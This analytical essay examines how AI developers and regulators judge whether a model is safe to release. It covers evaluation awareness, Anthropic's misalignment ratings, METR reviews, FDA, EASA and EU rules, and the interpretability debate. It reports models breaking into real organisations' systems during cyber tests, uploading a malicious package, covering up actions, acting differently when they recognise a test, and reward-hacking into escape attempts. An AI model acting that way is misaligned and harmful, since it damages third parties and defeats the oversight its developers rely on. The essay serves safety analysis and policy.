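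Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of test conversations normally and in 3% when steering suppresses its recognition that it is being tested. If steering away from an unrelated concept leaves the rate at 1%, recognising the test was probably holding back some misbehaviour. Without that control, the increase might be explained by steering disrupting the model. Even with the control, 3% is not an estimate of the rate in real use, where the model's activations would not be altered in this way.

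A comparison that finds no difference is harder to interpret, because recognition may have no effect on behaviour or the suppression may have removed only some of the signs. The "unsafe and risky code" component adds another possibility, since pushing it in either direction reduced the same behaviour. Suppression is therefore best used to find out how much a test result depends on the model recognising that it is being tested.

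Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6's explicit reasoning about being in training or a test had a moderate effect, mainly on the model's willingness to cooperate with misuse. It did not think this reasoning was hiding important problems, and cited improved tests, interpretability tools and the model's real behaviour in pilot use. For Mythos Preview, it again ran tests while suppressing signs of test recognition. It also found that unstated recognition in automated audit conversations was particularly common in scenarios about self-preservation in the face of shutdown or about highly autonomous agents in high-stakes situations, which are tests a decision maker would most want to rely on.

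Anthropic also relied on evidence from monitored internal use. Employees gave the model real work, so it had no artificial scenario to recognise, and any misbehaviour was direct evidence of how it behaved in use rather than a prediction from a test. An early version of Mythos Preview went into wide internal use on 24 February, six weeks before the system card appeared. The two cover-ups show that such use can reveal behaviour worth investigating.

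Internal use is a deployment, however, and a model could do damage before anyone noticed. For the first time, Anthropic arranged a 24-hour alignment review before allowing internal use. Internal use also covers only the kinds of work that Anthropic's employees do. Anthropic acknowledges that a model might in principle avoid acting, or act only in ways that stay unnoticed for months, if it needed to avoid getting caught. Anthropic thought this very unlikely for models up to the level of Opus 4.6, largely because it expected to see intermediate failures first. For Mythos Preview, it relied less on experience with earlier models, because the jump in ability was larger than between previous releases.

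### The break-ins of 2026

Events soon tested these judgements. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the live systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. The tests required the models to break into a machine on a network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. According to TechSpot, the models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research system, and all ran without the safeguards included in the public versions.

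Anthropic had found the three incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that this search missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6 in January 2026. A wider search then covered about 481 million transcripts. An automatic filter passed 9.2 million of them to Claude, which reviewed them and found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

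On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported a separate case in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that these testers had deliberately given the model internet access. A misconfiguration therefore cannot explain all the incidents.

Anthropic's initial analysis identified two faults in the models, according to the Japanese trade-press report *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* (ITmedia). One was motivated reasoning, a tendency to explain away evidence against an initial belief, such as that the setting was a simulation. The other was recklessness in pursuing the task. The company also blamed the test design. In at least one case, a real website had the same name as the fictional target.

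The incidents do not show that the models had secret goals, and in that respect they are consistent with the February and April conclusions. Anthropic had also already reported the general fault, describing Opus 4.6 as sometimes taking risky actions without permission and Mythos Preview as willing to take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks. But it had misjudged how far this behavior could go in a badly configured test.

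The January break-in is more damaging to the argument for Opus 4.6. Anthropic had inferred that its models probably lacked dangerous goals partly because it had seen no warning signs from earlier ones. But when it released Opus 4.6, it already had a record of a break-in by an early version of the model, which it did not discover in its files until August. Seeing no warning signs is weaker evidence if serious incidents can go unnoticed for seven months.

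In the break-ins, the models' belief that the targets were simulated probably made them more willing to attack real ones, whereas the usual concern about evaluation awareness is that it makes a model behave better. Revealing this effect would have required a test in which the model had permission to attack simulated targets and then met evidence that they were real, not just an ordinary honesty test with the signs of a test suppressed. Anthropic had not expected its interpretability work to find faults in unstudied contexts of this kind.

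A later experiment suggested one possible cause. Anthropic trained a model on 80 of its real training tasks in which models had exploited flaws in the grading, or could have done so. ITmedia reports that in simulations the resulting model tried to escape its test environment, attack outside systems and alter its own reward. Neither the same model before this training nor Anthropic's released models showed comparably dangerous behaviour. This evidence came from changing the training and comparing behaviour. A review had also found grading exploits, broken tasks or configuration errors in more than 10% of the training environments in use. Someone inspecting only the finished weights could not have counted these environments.

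### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's published ratings of misalignment risk changed little until the break-ins.

| Date | Model or report | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Pilot report | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Risk Report, focused on Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
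| June 2026 | Mythos 5 | Very low |
| August 2026 | Risk Report | Low |
| September 2026 | Mythos 5.1 | Low |
| November 2026 | Mythos 5.2 | Low |

The February rating appears in Anthropic's *Risk Report* for February 2026, which covers the company's models as a whole. In June, the summary of the Mythos 5 system card first gave the rating as "low", and Anthropic (2026) corrected it to "very low" to match the main text. On 24 July, six days before the company disclosed the break-ins, Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (2026) repeated the "very low" assessment of Fable 5, the general-release version of Mythos 5. The card also reported no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5.

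Three weeks later the rating had risen from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited the cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents were disclosed. Because the ratings are words, not probabilities, nobody can tell how much the estimate moved, or whether four break-ins in eight months were too many for a rating of "very low". The ratings concern catastrophic harm, which the break-ins did not cause.

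Anthropic's *Risk Report* for August 2026 makes a more detailed argument than February's. It separates known faults from unknown ones, and faults active across many contexts from those confined to a few. Its first claim is that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to reason and act without detection. Its stated limitations include that this claim may be wrong and that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes. Kumari adds in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that the company considers its current ways of measuring such awareness imperfect.

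In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi says he thinks evidence from natural-language autoencoders gives some reassurance about covert capabilities, but he objects that most of the other evidence comes from tests the models might recognise. He also doubts that Anthropic would notice serious misbehaviour in its logs, since it found the break-ins only when events at OpenAI prompted a retrospective review. Oddly, by his summary, Anthropic's claims about the models still led it to "very low" risk, but it then chose "low" because of increased uncertainty.

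Raising the rating was sensible, but it does not show which claim the break-ins had weakened. Bloomfield and Rushby's method requires attaching the doubt to a specific claim and tracing its effects on the claims that depend on it. If the doubt is about whether Anthropic notices warning signs, the company needs better monitoring and record searches. If it is about how models behave when they wrongly believe they are in a simulation, the company needs new tests and could look for internal signs of that belief.

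thezvi also lists, among the August disclosures, that Anthropic had exposed models' written reasoning to grading during training. This can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good, which makes the text a less reliable guide to what the model is doing. Activations become more valuable as a cross-check in that case, provided that developers do not train models to satisfy the activation-reading tools as well. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used the sparse autoencoder components to find problems in training but never as a direct training signal.

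In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi reports that by November Anthropic still rated the misalignment risk of its new model, Mythos 5.2, as low, and he tentatively agreed. The system card includes a test of whether the model publishes harmful content to public package registries, the online libraries from which programmers download code. Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to such a registry in one of the earlier incidents. The new test covers a context in which a model has already failed, but it cannot show where the next failure might occur.

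### What outside reviewers could check

The independent evaluator METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk arguments since the pilot. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions. When METR (2026) reviewed the Opus 4.6 report, it received non-public evidence and drew on its own measurements of the length of tasks the model could complete. A reviewer with such access can challenge the argument, but has not repeated the developer's inspection of the model.

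The review of the August misalignment argument was lighter. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi says METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low. Such a review can find a gap between the evidence and a claim, but the reviewers have to trust the inspection results.

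METR had much better access when it reviewed a different part of the same report, on whether AI could dangerously speed up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR and Anthropic disagreed about the models' effect on the pace of research, which outsiders can assess from company data without reading activations.

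Anthropic agreed to let METR independently investigate the break-ins, with access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. Anthropic says the initial agreement runs for eight weeks. While assembling material for METR, the company found transcripts that its first search had missed, so the arrangement was useful even before the investigation began. Outside scrutiny is also a check on how a company describes its own failures. Thezvi recounts that Anthropic, in a letter to Congress that it later retreated from, had called the incidents "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration".

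### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The other two leading developers have put more emphasis on evidence that does not require reading activations. In its system card for GPT-5 (August 2025), OpenAI reported using another model to check GPT-5's written reasoning for signs of deception. The monitoring model flagged 2.1% of responses, compared with 4.8% for the earlier o3. This method examines more than final answers, but written reasoning is still an output, and Anthropic says it has little confidence that any leading model's reasoning text is complete and accurate.

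Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro relied on behavioural tests, and its outside reviewers objected to this. The company does use probes on model activations to detect cyberattack requests, but these probes help decide whether a particular request is dangerous, not whether the model has a hidden goal.

Publication practices may exaggerate the differences, since companies can inspect models without reporting it. In early 2026 METR, an outside evaluator, assessed whether AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without their developers' permission. URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment · May 2026* (2026), which summarises the work, reports that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small unauthorised deployments, but not to make them hard to shut down. The assessment drew on 44 documented incidents of misalignment. It excluded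 indirect ways of undermining human control, such as quietly distorting safety research. These are the risks for which Anthropic's own analysis of Opus 4.6 had relied most on the model's apparent lack of bad intentions.

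## What approving bodies require, and whether inspection should be a condition

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind largely choose for themselves what evidence to gather before they release a model. A company that sells a diagnostic network, an aircraft component or a weapon has to satisfy an outside approving body. The table compares six sets of rules as of late 2026. None makes a clean inspection of the model's weights or activations a general condition of approval.

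| Rules | What the developer must show | Who checks | Must anyone look inside the model? | After approval or release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), AI medical devices | Safety and effectiveness for a stated use, usually by comparison with a device already on sale | FDA staff or, for some devices, an accredited outside reviewer | No | Incident reports and recalls; a new submission for major changes, unless the FDA agreed to them in advance |
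| European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), learned aircraft components (rules still in development) | Sound data, training and verification; performance that carries over to flight; suitable explanations | EASA | In part: engineers need explanations but can choose the method | Monitoring in operation; approval of changes |
| US Defense Department, autonomous weapons | Reliable performance in realistic conditions; room for human judgement over the use of force | Military testers, then senior officials | No | New tests after changes |
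| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Risk management, suitable data, records, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and security | The provider itself for most listed uses; an independent body for many products | Only as a last resort, at the independent body's request | Monitoring plan; reports of serious incidents; new assessment after a substantial change |
| EU Code of Practice, most capable general-purpose models | That the developer has assessed the most serious risks and found them acceptable | The developer, usually with outside evaluators; the EU's AI Office receives a report | No | Monitoring; incident reports; updated risk assessments |
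| California's SB 53, frontier models | A published safety framework and a report on each new model | Nobody before release; the state can sue over violations | No | Reports of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days |

The last two are not approvals in the usual sense, because a developer does not have to wait for a licence.

### Medical devices

Manufacturers get most AI medical devices onto the US market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reports a 2026 study that found that only three of 1,357 authorised AI devices had been tested for whether they improve patients' health.

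Clinical performance studies are more common, and they may reduce later recalls. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed 903 devices, of which 43 were recalled, typically about 15 months after authorisation. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% for those with one, but the gap narrowed after adjusting for other differences. For a typical device with no reported problems, they estimated a 4.9% chance of recall within a year without a study and 3.7% with one, with widely overlapping margins of error. The most common reported problems among the recalled devices concerned how people used them (12 of 43), and inspecting the weights would not have found these.

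Every update replaces a model's weights, but the FDA can approve planned updates in advance. Under its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can describe the changes it plans and the tests each new version must pass. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counts such plans for only 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024. The agency's broader advice, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), is still a draft. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the FDA aims to finalise it in the fiscal year that began in October 2026.

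The FDA is considering a different approach for devices built on generative models, which it described in an August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper sets no policy. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the agency doubts it is practical to test a representative sample of inputs and outputs when their range is so large. The agency is considering an assessment of competence inspired by how clinicians earn their credentials. It would evaluate the finished device as configured for use, "not the foundation model standing alone". A foundation model is a general-purpose model on which other companies build products.

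In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) describes a two-stage assessment. Benchmark tests would first measure a device's clinical knowledge, analysis and safety behaviour. The manufacturer would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, for example by running the device silently beside clinicians or trying it on actors who play patients. The required evidence would depend on how much the device does by itself and how badly an error could hurt someone. The assessment of the hospital's medication checker would be lighter while a pharmacist reads every order than if the checker could release drugs alone.

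Evaluating the finished device leaves little room for inspection, since a company that builds on someone else's model may not have that model's weights. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes the idea of a voluntary, confidential file that the developer of a foundation model would give the FDA and that device makers could refer to. Including inspection results in this file could help, because each device maker would not have to obtain them separately.

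The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards, which Lenz notes it has been reluctant to do in the past. Konrad and colleagues cite a review of 692 FDA device documents in which only 62 (9.0%) contained a prospective post-market study, meaning one planned in advance to follow the device in use. Some manufacturers may monitor their devices without mentioning it in these documents, but with so few planned studies reported, the FDA has little basis for assuming that monitoring will catch problems missed at approval.

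### Aircraft and weapons

EASA comes closest to asking for an understanding of the model. In traditional aviation software, engineers trace each line of code to a requirement, which they cannot do with learned weights. EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning replaces this with "learning assurance". The applicant has to justify the data and the training, show that performance will carry over from the test data to flight, and check that the software installed on the aircraft still behaves like the trained model.

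The paper also sets objectives for explainability, with different explanations for engineers, accident investigators and pilots, but does not prescribe how to produce them. Formal proof is one possible way to support a claim of robustness, and EASA has studied it with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace. Formal proof would suit a component such as the collision-avoidance networks. The concept paper covers systems that assist people or work with them, and leaves more autonomous ones for later. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications based on this work.

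The US Defense Department relies mainly on testing and on the people in charge. The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires that autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Testers must show that a weapon works in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt, and that failures leading to unintended attacks are unlikely. Senior officials must approve most such weapons before development and again before fielding, although the deputy secretary can waive this review for urgent military need. Later changes to a weapon require new tests. The department's testing guidance from 2024 and 2025 applies similar principles to AI-enabled systems in general.

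The directive also invokes the department's ethical principles for AI, one of which calls for auditable methods, data sources and documentation. Good records can meet that standard without anyone examining the model's activations. Leaving out such an examination is a serious omission for weapons, because an enemy has a strong motive to plant a backdoor with a trigger that realistic tests will not contain. TrojAI scanners have known detection rates for some kinds of backdoor, so a search for triggers is the most obvious addition to the department's requirements.

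### European and Californian law

The EU AI Act counts a use as high-risk if it could seriously endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. Examples on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include AI safety components in transport and in robot-assisted surgery. The Act excludes military systems and leaves most of aviation to EASA.

The EU AI Act's high-risk requirements are not yet in force. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that an amendment in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as critical infrastructure and law enforcement, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system already on the market by the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. A supplier that starts selling an X-ray network in July 2028 could therefore keep selling it under the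 existing medical device rules. According to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the amendment also means that providers need a monitoring plan but no longer have to follow an official template for it.

An independent body assessing a system under the Act's own procedure can ask for the trained model and its parameters, but only after all other reasonable means have proved insufficient. This order makes sense for most faults, since documents and tests take less work to check. It works badly for a backdoor, because a backdoored model can pass every other check, leaving the assessor with no grounds to request access.

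General-purpose models come under separate duties that the amendment did not postpone, and the EU has been able to fine their providers since 2 August 2026. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Developers who sign it assess the risks of models that could pose them on a very large scale, decide whether those risks are acceptable and report to the AI Office. The code allows many evaluation methods and does not require model inspection. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the AI Office has also gained powers over certain systems built on general-purpose models, including the power to carry out inspections. These resemble a competition regulator's inspections of a company and do not involve reading a model's activations.

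California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires disclosure. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, with each new model, a report that summarises their risk assessments. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, explains that the state trusts companies to design their own safeguards, requires them to disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies some means to check it. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. The report also says that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models, and that without one the state will find it easier to trust companies than to check their evidence.

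### Should a brain scan come before release?

The best-known argument for inspection as a release test is *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He hopes for a "brain scan" that would have a high chance of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power and weaknesses that let users get around safeguards. Developers would scan a model, train it to correct what they found and scan it again, as a doctor might use an MRI before and after treatment. He expects these scans to become a key part of how companies test and deploy the most capable models.

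His main reason is that behaviour is poor evidence when the suspected fault is deceit. He compares relying on it to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. He also thinks inspection could put limits on a model's possible errors, which would allow uses that opacity now blocks.

However, Amodei did not want the law to require such a scan, "at least at this stage", because he thought the practice was so new that it was unclear what a law should require. He preferred requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, including any use of inspection before release. Anthropic had suggested this approach for California, and SB 53 broadly follows it but does not single out inspection.

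Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Little evidence so far suggests that it will meet that goal. In AuditBench, tools that read activations made almost no difference on average, and Anthropic missed a deliberately misaligned model in its own rehearsal for Claude Mythos Preview.

In *Interpretability as Alignment*, Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) argue for a much larger role for inspection, as the evidence for private audits, certificates, insurance and purchasing rules. Developers would design models from the start to have separable parts and to keep permanent records linking each decision to the parts that produced it. A regulator might then confirm that a model's decision rules comply with discrimination law. This is only a plan, and they concede that current methods need a lot of expert labour and do not scale to frontier models.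 They also warn of "explanation theater", in which a model is certified on the basis of a persuasive account of its internals that would fail a proper test.

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, once shared the view that only inspection could provide highly reliable safeguards. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he explains why he gave it up. Advocates of inspection usually argue that a clever deceiver can fake its words but would find it much harder to fake its thoughts. Nanda agrees that outputs are unreliable, but objects that these advocates don't hold inspection to the same standard. The tools introduce their own errors, and an analyst who finds no sign of deception may have missed it. He is also not very confident in forecasting how far the research will progress.

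He expects neither inspection nor behavioural testing to provide high reliability for systems far more capable than people, which he tentatively defines as a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. For the dangerous but less capable systems that will come first, he recommends combining imperfect defences. Besides inspection, these could include:

- having another model read the written reasoning for signs of bad intent
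- editing that reasoning so that the model believes it has ruled out a test
- putting the same questions to many copies and looking for contradictions
- setting traps that tempt a model to reveal its aims

As with repeated audits, the layers help most if they fail independently. Six independent layers that each catch 70% of dangerous models would together miss 0.3^6, or about 0.07%, of them, which meets the 99.9% standard. But if 5% of dangerous models can evade all six, more layers of the same kinds cannot raise the share caught above 95%. Inspection is worth adding if it catches some of the dangerous models that the other layers miss, even if it catches fewer overall.

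Nanda has since put this view into practice. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) describes his team's shift from trying to reverse-engineer models completely towards methods it can test on concrete safety tasks. He told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes" because they are simple and work.

He and Amodei disagree less than their titles suggest. Both want inspection used alongside other evidence, and a tool that finds most problems could meet Anthropic's goal while still falling far short of 99.9%. They differ mainly over how good inspection can become, and a regulator can decide what to require now without settling that question.

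### Verification Coverage

Konrad and colleagues ask what must be in place around a model before anyone may rely on it. They favor approving specific uses because ability can vary sharply between similar tasks. A single approval for the model would cover both the tasks where it helps and those where it makes results worse. In a field experiment they cite, consultants with AI did better on many tasks but were 19 percentage points less likely to solve one complex management problem correctly.

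Their proposed measure, Verification Coverage, has six components. Each scores 1 if it is present and well enough documented, and 0 if not. The overall result is the lowest score:

VC = min(*v*₁, *v*₂, *v*₃, *v*₄, *v*₅, *v*₆)

A single zero therefore blocks approval, whatever the other five scores are. Evaluators may also publish a weighted average, but it must never replace the six separate scores. If all six scores are one, the responsible body may consider approval but does not have to grant it.

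The table applies this to the hospital's medication checker, with invented details.

| Component | Question | The hospital's plan | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain coverage | How much of the real use falls within the approved scope? | Software blocks orders for children, chemotherapy and intensive care; logs put 99% of the rest in scope | 1 |
| Verifier strength | Can someone check the outputs? | A pharmacist reads every order, and trials with planted errors show that she still catches dangerous ones | 1 |
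| Monitoring | Would a valid statistical plan detect failures and drift? | Staff count the errors that people report | 0 |
| Accountability | Is a named party responsible? | The chief pharmacist | 1 |
| Contestability | Can affected people get reasons and appeal? | Doctors and patients can request a review, with an answer the same day | 1 |
| Revocation | Are there set triggers for withdrawal and a person who must act on them? | The chief pharmacist withdraws the checker after any serious harm, and the second pharmacist returns | 1 |

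An equally weighted average would be 0.83, which looks respectable. Under the weakest-link rule the score is 0, and the hospital can see what it has to fix. Errors that nobody noticed are missing from any record of reported errors, including the pharmacy's log.

The hospital can't fix this just by counting more carefully, either. Suppose the wards place 1,000 orders a day and 1 in 200 is dangerous, or about 35 a week. If the checker's miss rate rose from 2% to 5%, average weekly misses would rise from 0.7 to about 1.8, too small a change to distinguish from chance. The hospital could instead give the checker 300 test orders known to be dangerous each week, and expect 6 misses at the old rate and 15 at the new one. An alarm set at 11 misses would go off in about 4% of weeks if the miss rate hadn't changed, and would have an almost 90% chance of catching the rise in its first week. Test orders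 can reveal a change in the model but not in the patients or drugs, so pharmacists would also need to re-read a random sample of real orders. With both checks in place, the monitoring score becomes 1.

Even an excellent inspection of the weights would not have changed the zero. The rule is useful here because it stops a hospital from substituting impressive technical evidence for a necessary routine.

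The scoring has two weaknesses. First, it measures whether people can check and control a deployment, but not how well the model performs. A checker that missed half of all dangerous orders could score six out of six, so the hospital still needs a separate limit on errors. Second, someone has to decide what counts as sufficient, and a score of 0 or 1 doesn't show how close that decision was.

Konrad and colleagues rate five existing regimes as high, medium or low on each of six components, and every regime has at least one low rating. Medical devices and credit are low on monitoring, hiring tools on revocation, and self-driving cars and critical infrastructure on contestability, while criminal justice is low on four of the six. Under a strict application that counts low as zero, a deployment that met only its regime's requirements would fail in all five fields. The ratings are the researchers'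 own judgements, meant as a diagnosis, and do not measure compliance with the law.

### How far the comparison with surgeons goes

Konrad and colleagues' comparison with licensed surgeons shows that approval without inspection can succeed. But medical boards have never been able to read a surgeon's intentions, so the comparison does not show that inspection is unnecessary where it is possible. It also relies on features of human failures that AI failures may lack.

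Surgeons' faults are mostly independent, but copies of one model share the same faults. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each treat 300 patients a year, and 1 surgeon in 1,000 has a hidden fault that harms 1 patient in 100. If each hospital employs one surgeon, on average one surgeon has the fault and harms three patients a year. If all the hospitals use copies of one model with the same chance of a fault, there is a 99.9% chance that it harms nobody and a 0.1% chance that it harms 3,000 patients a year. The average harm is the same, but a faulty model would harm patients at all the hospitals at the same time.

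Shared faults can also be easier to catch. A regulator that pools reports should notice a fault that produces three thousand cases a year, or about eight a day, much sooner than one that produces three a year, and it can then withdraw every copy at once. That advantage disappears if the fault stays dormant until a certain date or input and then appears everywhere.

Licensing also depends on a board being able to learn from the first failures. A board can suspend a surgeon after several bad operations, but withdrawing a weapon does not undo an attack that starts a war. Societies don't rely on a licence alone when one person could do irreversible damage. The US armed forces, for instance, require at least two authorised people to be present for work on nuclear weapons. Part of the lesson for AI is to limit what any one system can do by itself, and a second copy of the same model can't take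 the place of a second person.

Even with people, licensing has its worst record on deliberate concealment. The British family doctor Harold Shipman kept his licence while killing patients over more than two decades, and the official inquiry identified 215 victims. Closer monitoring of his patients' deaths might have exposed him earlier, because he killed repeatedly. Monitoring would reveal no such pattern in a model that behaved well until it had one decisive opportunity.

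Konrad and colleagues accept that inspection is necessary where it is "the uniquely reliable signal" of deceptive aims, but they reject it as a universal requirement, citing the flawed 53-point figure from Basu and colleagues. Even if that figure were sound, it would show only that researchers may be unable to correct a model. An approving body doesn't need to correct the problem, because it can refuse approval once it detects it. Nanda raises a stronger objection, that inspection may not be reliable enough to detect the problem.

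### What a requirement could ask for

Requiring every model to pass an inspection would be premature. If 1 model in 100 is faulty, an audit that catches 60% of faulty models and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones would reject about eight sound models for every faulty one, and would certify the remaining 40% of faulty models. A legal pass mark would also give developers a reason to train models until the warning signs disappeared, even if the fault remained.

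A duty to inspect for a named hazard and report the result is easier to defend. The approving body would specify the hazard, such as a planted trigger in a targeting network. The developer would report which search it ran, on which version of the model, and the search's detection and false-alarm rates in blind trials. An outside team would have enough access to repeat the search. An alarm would lead to an investigation before any refusal of approval, and a clean result would count for only as much as the measured rates justified. The FDA's proposed file on foundation models, the reports under the EU code and the reports under SB 53 could all include this information.

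Whether inspection is required should depend on the use as well as the model. If a pharmacist effectively checks every order, she could catch an error caused by a trigger that inspection missed in the medication checker, so the hospital can reasonably treat a search of the model's weights as supporting evidence. If the hospital wants the checker to release drugs without anyone reading the order, approval should require a trigger search with measured detection rates. A supplier's refusal to allow that search would be a good reason to keep the pharmacist's check.
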